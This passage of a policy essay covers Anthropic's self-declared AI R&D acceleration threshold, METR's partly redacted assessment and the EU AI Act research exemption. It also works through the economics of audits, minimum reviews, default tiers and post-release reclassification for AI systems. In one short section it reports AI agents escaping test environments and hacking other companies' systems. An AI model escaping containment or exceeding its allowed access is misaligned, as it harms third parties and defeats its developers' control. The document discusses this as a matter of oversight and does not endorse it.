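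Both positions are consistent with the same evidence. A researcher who sees a 40% chance that the models crossed the threshold can say both that they plausibly did and that they probably didn't. The company can wait if the standard is "more likely than not", but must act if it is "cannot rule out". At 40%, waiting would be right only if the burden of the safeguards exceeded 40% of the harm they would avert. Anthropic's wording mixes the standards, because the company must observe or expect the doubling, but automation's part in it need only be plausible.

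### What METR found and what it could publish

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff examined Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, without payment from the company. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

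Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

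METR subjectively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls also don't measure the overall pace of research, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for the result.

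Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the two figures are more consistent than they seem. If AI doubles overall progress without extra compute, it must speed up the discovery of better methods by a factor of 2 to 3. If that discovery depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, researchers must be 4 to 9 times as productive, and by now perhaps 10, because the easier ideas are gone. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report. Cotra read the public version as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally.

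Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

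The company's reason has some merit. If the redacted pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could hasten the danger that the threshold is meant to detect. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reader cannot tell which motive explains a particular redaction. A regulator with a legal right to read the full report in confidence would avoid this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the full report.

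### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its position changed over successive filings with the US securities regulator. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current ones.

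One day before that last filing, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

Acting on expectations has a good argument behind it, because benchmarks can show faster progress only after the faster research has happened. METR thinks the models may already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, nearly four months before the filing of 10 November. At double speed, research in that time would make almost eight months of progress at the old pace.

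However, outsiders can't check what a developer expects. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects and when, and the company's forecasts were among the material that METR could not publish. A developer that wanted to stay out of the tier could lower its forecast. A regulator could address this by accepting a forecast as a reason to move a model to a higher tier, but never as a reason to keep it in its current one.

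It is also unclear how much difference the determination made. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy already contained plans for this threshold, such as keeping a comprehensive log of its AI development and using AI to search it for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December.

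### Models at work before release

Tests before release can come too late for a model the company already uses. Brinsa reports that METR dated each model from when it became available to most of Anthropic's employees, including models the company never released. From that date, the model can help build its successor.

Including internal models also changes the measured pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looks only at public models can argue that capability jumped once and the pace did not change lastingly. Recent internal models make that argument hard to defend, and adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to try them.

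A developer could test each model before letting its own staff use it. Anthropic's August report describes such a review for the danger of misaligned models. This review is harder to do well than one before release, because the company has had less time to learn what the model can do and its researchers are waiting to use it.

### Whether the research exemption applies

European regulators are now looking at what happens during testing. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, wrote that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In July, for example, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. By mid-October, according to The Next Web, the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

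Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The exemption is meant to let developers find out whether a model is dangerous before they have to meet every duty in the Act.

Under the same article, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that an agent that attacks another company's servers is being tested in those conditions. The developer could reply that it never meant to run such a test and that the agent escaped by accident. The Commission might have a stronger argument in its position that a model is already on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product it sells. But that position would not cover a model that the company had only tested.

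If the exemption covers everything before release, a developer could use a model internally for six months, and let it do much of the work on its successor, before having to give the Commission an evaluation. If the exemption ends when staff start to rely on the model for ordinary work, the evaluation would be due around the time the model begins to affect its successor. The Commission would then need to know when that reliance began, and only the developer has the records.

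## Audits, minimum review and reclassification

Questionnaires, compute totals and capability tests all depend partly on records that only the developer holds. A regulator can check some of those records, limit what a developer gains from a low estimate, or move a system to another tier after release. These measures help even when the first estimate was bad, but each one requires money and staff time.

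### Which claims to check

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers an investor who cannot see a firm's profit without paying for an audit. Under the best fixed rule, the firm promises to pay a set sum, and the investor audits only when the firm says it earned too little to pay in full. When the firm does pay in full, the investor has no reason to audit because it is owed nothing more. Similarly, a developer can get a lighter review by claiming that its system is low-risk. A developer that puts its system in the heavy tier has accepted the full review, so the regulator has little reason to suspect it of lying.

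A fixed rule of this kind requires an audit of every low report. Townsend also shows that random audits can leave both sides better off. If the penalty is large enough, a modest chance of an audit deters lying as well as a guaranteed audit does, and it costs less.

How high that chance must be depends on what the lie saves. In the model of Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, people report how harmful their own act was and pay a set charge for it. The authority then examines some of them and punishes false reports. Applied to review tiers, their formula is

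audit rate = (H − B) / (M − B)

where H is the cost of the heavy tier, B is the cost of the tier the developer claims, and M is the most a company can lose in total, counting both the review and the fine. For a light tier that costs nothing, this is the same as the earlier condition for when understating pays.

Suppose 1,000 developers classify their own systems. The heavy tier costs €300,000, the middle tier €100,000 and the light tier nothing, and a developer caught lying loses €1.3 million in total.

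| Tier claimed | Claims | Audit rate needed | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 600 | 23% | 138 |
| Middle | 300 | 17% | 50 |
| Heavy | 100 | 0% | 0 |

The regulator needs 188 audits. If it audited all three tiers at the same rate, it would need 231 for the same effect.

In this model, the best scheme also punishes lies as heavily as possible and doesn't punish truthful reports. A developer that raises its own estimate should therefore pay for the heavier review but no fine. Kaplow and Shavell add that rewards for honesty could improve the scheme further, although authorities don't usually pay them. As a similar incentive, a regulator could pay half the cost of the heavy review for developers that volunteer for it. An honest developer would then pay €150,000 instead of €300,000, and the audit rate needed for light-tier claims would fall from 23% to 12%.

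### When no audit rate is high enough

These rates assume that an audit always uncovers a false claim. If it does so only 60% of the time, the required audit rate for the light tier rises from 23% to 38%. The smallest company in the earlier table of AI Act fines risked at most €150,000, and deterring it took a 67% chance of detection. With audits that work 60% of the time, the required audit rate for that company is 111%, so it would still profit from lying even if the regulator audited every claim.

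Staff shortages have a similar effect. Suppose a regulator can audit only 5% of low-risk claims, and the maximum fine is again €150,000. Even perfect audits can then deter lying only if the heavy tier costs at most about €7,900 extra. The actual extra cost could easily be 40 times as large.

A regulator can partly get around a cap on fines by treating a dishonest company more strictly in future. US air pollution regulators, for instance, inspect plants much more often after labelling them high-priority violators. If the small company also had to put its next product through a €300,000 review it would otherwise have avoided, the required audit rate would fall from 67% to 40% with perfect audits. This works only if the company expects to release another product.

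Audits can also punish honest companies. Kaplow and Shavell point out that if a scheme works perfectly, everyone who has done harm admits it, so the only people the authority punishes for false reports are innocent people whom an examiner misjudged. This is a serious problem for impact estimates, because even honest assessors can give very different scores. A regulator could reduce it by fining companies only for false statements of fact, such as claiming that recruiters read every application when they don't. If the auditor disagrees with a forecast, the regulator can change the tier without imposing a fine.

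A successful scheme may also look like a waste of money, since most audits will find nothing. If a government cuts the audit budget for that reason, lying becomes profitable again.

### Auditors whom companies do not choose

Many regulators leave the checking to private auditors, whom the audited company usually selects and pays. The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire such an auditor since 1996. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator.

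*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. The researchers chose about half the plants at random, assigned each an auditor by lottery, and paid the auditors from a central fund. The fee of about $900 was enough to cover the work. The other plants kept the old system. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

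Most audit reports under the old system were false. Plants that reported a payment had spent about $480 on an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors had probably skipped measurements. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. They also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, when only 19% were in that range. If plants had been aiming to stay just below the limit, as solar developers did with 49.9 MW, the repeat measurements would have shown the same cluster.

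Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. Some auditing firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the trial. Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations.

Almost all of that fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator often imposed its harshest penalties on plants at more than ten times the limit, but rarely on those slightly over it. Accurate reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where a penalty was likely to follow. They also did nothing about the roughly 30% of plants in each group that filed no report.

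Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the comparison wasn't randomised. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They also warn that the effect might fade if auditors and the people checking them began to collude. The results persuaded Gujarat's regulator to require random assignment from 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

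An AI regulator could copy most of this by collecting a levy from developers, assigning assessors from an approved list, and having a second team repeat one assessment in five. Accuracy pay would be harder to copy, because two AI assessors can disagree in good faith about how much harm a hiring tool will do, whereas two engineers who sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers. The regulator could limit accuracy pay to results that a second team can reproduce, such as test scores. It might also assign each assessor to a developer for several years, since learning how a complex system works takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason.

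### What random checks miss

The same four economists also tested a lottery for choosing which plants to inspect, whereas the earlier lottery decided who audited each plant. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the Gujarat regulator doubled the inspection rate at a group of plants and had to choose the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

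The extra inspections found fewer extreme violators than inspections of plants the inspectors chose themselves. When inspectors chose, they visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues built a model of these choices and estimated that inspections reduce pollution three times as much when the regulator chooses the plants as when the same number of inspections are assigned at random. The factor of three comes from simulations, so it is less certain than the weak effect of the extra inspections, which the experiment measured directly.

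Purely random checks therefore waste effort when inspectors already know something about whom to suspect. Even limited knowledge can be enough, judging by the Gujarat regulator, whose information Duflo and colleagues describe as poor. But targeting can be worthless. The risk score that England's hospital regulator planned to use identified poor care no better than chance.

A regulator can test whether its targeting works by keeping a few of its checks random. Suppose 50 of 1,000 light-tier claims are false and the regulator can check 100. Random checks would find 5 false claims on average, and targeted checks would find 15 if they were three times as effective. With 80 targeted checks and 20 random ones, the regulator would find 13 on average, and it could compare the share of false claims found in each group.

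Twenty random checks a year are too few to estimate the overall rate of false claims from one year's results. After five years the regulator would have 100 checks, and if 5 found false claims, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 11%. The random checks also give companies that look harmless some risk of an audit, but that risk is only about 2%, far below the rates in the table. Targeting catches more of the lies that look suspicious but does little to deter the less suspicious ones.

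### A minimum that no estimate can reduce

A regulator that cannot catch enough false claims can make them less rewarding. Bank regulators did this after years of letting banks' own risk estimates determine how much capital they needed. Under the output floor, part of the international Basel reforms of 2017, a bank that uses its own models must also calculate its requirement by a standard method with fixed weights for each type of loan. Its models cannot reduce the requirement below 72.5% of the standard figure.

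Suppose the standard method requires a bank to hold €800 million in capital and the bank's own models require €480 million. The floor raises the requirement to €580 million, and it would stay there even if the bank adjusted its models to produce €300 million. The floor limits how much a bank can save by understating its requirement, but it doesn't prevent understatement. A bank whose accurate models give €700 million can still adjust them to give €580 million.

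The floor applies to the bank's total, so a very low estimate for one set of loans can escape notice if the estimates for other loans are high. This makes some sense for capital, because the same capital can absorb losses on any loan. But a minimum review, meaning a level of scrutiny that no self-reported estimate can reduce, has to apply to each system, because carefully examining a company's translation tool does not protect anyone from its hiring tool.

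Under a direct translation of the Basel rule, the regulator would set a standard review for hiring tools, costing €300,000, and the developer's own estimate could reduce the cost by at most 27.5%, or €82,500. A 35% chance of detection, rather than 67%, would then be enough to deter a company facing a €150,000 fine. But the maker of a harmless tool would still pay €217,500. If 900 of 1,000 systems are harmless, the minimum would cost their makers about €196 million in total.

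A much smaller minimum barely changes the incentive to lie. If every hiring tool had to undergo at least €30,000 of review, a false claim would still save €270,000, and the required chance of detection would fall only from 67% to 64%. A small minimum is useful mainly because it can detect false claims. The quick check in the earlier example cost €20,000 and caught 88% of high-impact systems. If every low-risk claim had to pass such a check, the chance of detection would be 88%, enough to deter even the small company. But the 88% comes from scenarios that nobody had written to mislead, so the check would probably catch a smaller share of dishonest companies. It would work best if it focused on a few facts that outsiders can confirm, such as what a customer uses the tool for.

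Minimum review is arguably justified even if every developer is honest, because noisy estimates give some dangerous systems low ratings. Canada's scheme could have one outsider read every Level I form, which would take little work and might have caught the answers that kept the Knockri hiring tool at Level I.

A company can still try to get a lower minimum by misdescribing its product. If hiring tools have a minimum of €20,000 and document sorters have none, some companies that sell hiring tools will call them document sorters. The standard categories therefore have to be based on facts that are harder to dispute than an impact score.

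### Default tiers and the burden of proof

Regulators will never examine some claims, so it matters whether a claim takes effect without review. Under the AI Act, it does for uses on the Act's list but not for models above its compute threshold.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are high-impact. The makers of 40 of these accept the heavy tier. The makers of the other 60 claim their systems are low-risk, as do the makers of all 900 harmless systems. The regulator has time to examine half of these 960 claims, chosen at random, and correctly judges 90% of those it examines.

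| Tier for unexamined claims | Missed cases | Needless reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 33 | 45 |
| Heavy | 3 | 495 |

The heavy default adds 480 full reviews. Of these, 30 catch high-impact systems that the light default would miss and 450 are needless, or 15 needless reviews for each useful one. At the earlier figures of €0.3 million per full review and €5 million of harm averted for each high-impact system, the extra reviews cost €144 million and avert €150 million of harm, so the heavy default is slightly better. If reviewing a high-impact system averted only €4 million of harm, the light default would be better.

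This is the same 6% cut-off as before, since 60 of the 960 claims, or 6.25%, come from high-impact systems. A heavy default makes sense for a group of products if more than about 6% of its unexamined claims of low risk are false. That might well be true of tools that evaluate job applicants, but it almost certainly isn't true of business software in general, where a heavy default would give the regulator too many applications for low-risk products such as calendar apps.

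Putting the burden of proof on the developer is a separate choice, because it matters only once someone examines the claim. It means that if the examiner can't tell which tier is right, the system goes into the upper one. The earlier examples support this rule when a missed case is much worse than a needless review. But a regulator that adopts only this rule and lets unexamined claims stand will still miss every high-impact system it doesn't have time to examine.

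A developer that has to prove its case can also choose which evidence to show. Suppose a dangerous system has a 10% chance of passing a safety test. If the developer runs ten independent versions of the test and submits only the best result, the system has a 65% chance of appearing to pass. Developers would therefore need to register each test before running it and report every result.

A heavy default shifts the burden of delay to developers. If unexamined systems can stay on sale, developers lose nothing when the authority is slow. If systems must wait for review, developers have a reason to submit clear evidence and to press the government to hire more reviewers, though they may also press it to weaken the rule.

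### Changing the tier after release

Once a system is in use, the regulator can replace part of the forecast with facts about its actual effects. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 publicly reported AI incidents from 2020 to 2026. The organisations' own monitoring had detected only 24 (5%). The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits. Companies probably detect a larger share of all incidents, because faults they fix quietly may never appear in a public database. But a regulator that relied only on developers' reports would hear late about many of the failures that become public.

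In 77% of the incidents, the same study found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires. This is not the share of companies that broke the law, because the researchers searched incident reports for keywords, and an article about a faulty system may not mention how its maker monitored it. They also found far better compliance where internal monitoring had detected the problem (87.5% compared with 5.3%). This comparison is partly circular, because they judged whether monitoring existed partly by how the incident came to light.

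Mumtaz and colleagues found signs of a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of the incidents. So systems can be corrected after release, but in these cases the correction mostly came after the harm.

The number of people affected is probably the easiest trigger. A hiring tool could start in the light tier and move up when it has processed 10,000 applications, and again at 100,000. Cloud companies and customers can confirm the count, so a developer who reports a false figure risks being caught, as Danish taxpayers did if they misreported their salaries. The law would have to apply the threshold to all versions of a product combined, or a developer could stay under it by selling the same tool under five names. A count also doesn't measure severity, so it works best within a single type of use.

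Incident counts are harder to interpret. A popular tool will attract more complaints than an obscure one even if it is safer, so the trigger should depend on the complaint rate. Suppose hiring tools normally draw one serious complaint for every 10,000 applicants. A tool with 20,000 applicants should draw about two, and it would draw six or more by chance less than 2% of the time, so six would be a reasonable trigger for a closer look. But if the regulator follows 1,000 such tools, about 17 will reach six by chance in each period, so the trigger should lead to a quick check before any full review.

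A developer has a reason not to file an incident report if the report can raise its system's tier. By the same reasoning as for audits, a developer that reports promptly should face at most a heavier review, while one that hides an incident should also face a large fine. Complaints from applicants and customers provide a check on the developer's reports.

The best source of information about a change of use is often the customer, such as the retail chain whose recruiters stopped reading low-ranked applications. A regulator could require large customers to confirm once a year how they use a tool and who makes the final decision. If a customer's answer differs from the developer's, the regulator knows the case is worth examining without having to estimate any harm.

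Employees can report problems that customers and regulators can't see. If 20 employees know that an impact estimate is false and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 33% chance that at least one will. That is more than the 23% needed in the main example, and it costs the regulator very little. The chances may not be independent, because a company that frightens one employee into silence probably frightens the others too. Legal protection for whistleblowers can therefore improve detection as much as a large number of extra audits. The regulator still has to check each tip, since an employee with a grudge can be wrong.

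A regulator could also grant approval that is limited in time and scale. Suppose the hiring tool has a fault that wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000, and it takes six months for anyone to notice. With 100,000 applicants a month, the fault would harm 600 people. If provisional approval limited the tool to 5,000 applicants a month, the fault would harm 30. The approval would expire unless the developer came back with results, so the tool would not stay on the market just because the regulator had too few staff to review it.

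A limited release reveals common faults much better than rare ones. If a fault affected one applicant in 100,000, a trial of 30,000 people would probably include no one affected by it. The developer would have a clean record and could apply for full approval in good faith.

Systems should also be able to move to a lighter tier. If a system that has served a million people without serious trouble can never leave the heavy tier, the regulator keeps spending time on it that newer systems need. But a clean record should count only if someone outside the company was in a position to notice harm. Otherwise developers would benefit from not looking for faults.

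### Costs, reviewer shortages and sudden harm

Most of these measures would burden small companies more than large ones. A €20,000 check is trivial for a company with €2 billion in turnover but may equal a few months' salary for a developer at a start-up. Exempting small companies entirely would be a mistake, because capped fines deter them least and their tools can reach millions of people through one large customer. It would be better to pay for the minimum check from a levy that rises with turnover. The Gujarat trial, which covered small and medium-sized plants, paid its auditors centrally so that the plants did not have to pay the higher fee.

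Finding enough qualified people may be harder. Europe's medical device reform required more assessments than assessors could do, and AI assessors are probably scarcer. Audits need fewer people than reviewing everything. If an audit takes 20 hours, the 188 audits in the first example take 3,760 hours, while full reviews of all 900 low-risk claims at 100 hours each would take 90,000. Better pay would also attract some people. The Gujarat trial paid almost twice the usual fee, and more auditors volunteered than it could use, but those auditors already had the right training. AI companies may already employ most of the people a regulator would need to test an advanced model for dangerous abilities.

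Heavy review by default requires far more work from reviewers than audits do, so it is the measure most likely to fail for lack of staff. A government that can't pay for enough reviewers should limit the default to a few uses rather than adopt a broad one and then postpone it.

The objection that correcting a tier after release can come too late is harder to answer. A hiring tool harms applicants one at a time, so a regulator can step in before it harms many more. But an AI agent that breaks into other companies' computers may do most of its damage in a single night. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't withdraw the copies, so moving the model to a higher tier a month later achieves little. Audits after release have the same weakness, and a fine doesn't deter a company that believes its model is safe.

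For such systems, the regulator has to do its work before release, through a minimum review that covers the worst plausible outcome. It still has to identify these systems, but it can ask questions that are easier to answer than how much harm a system will do, such as whether the developer can switch off every copy, how many people or computers the system can reach in a day, and how long a failure would go unnoticed. A developer can answer these wrongly or dishonestly too, but an engineer can test most of the answers by trying to shut the system down.
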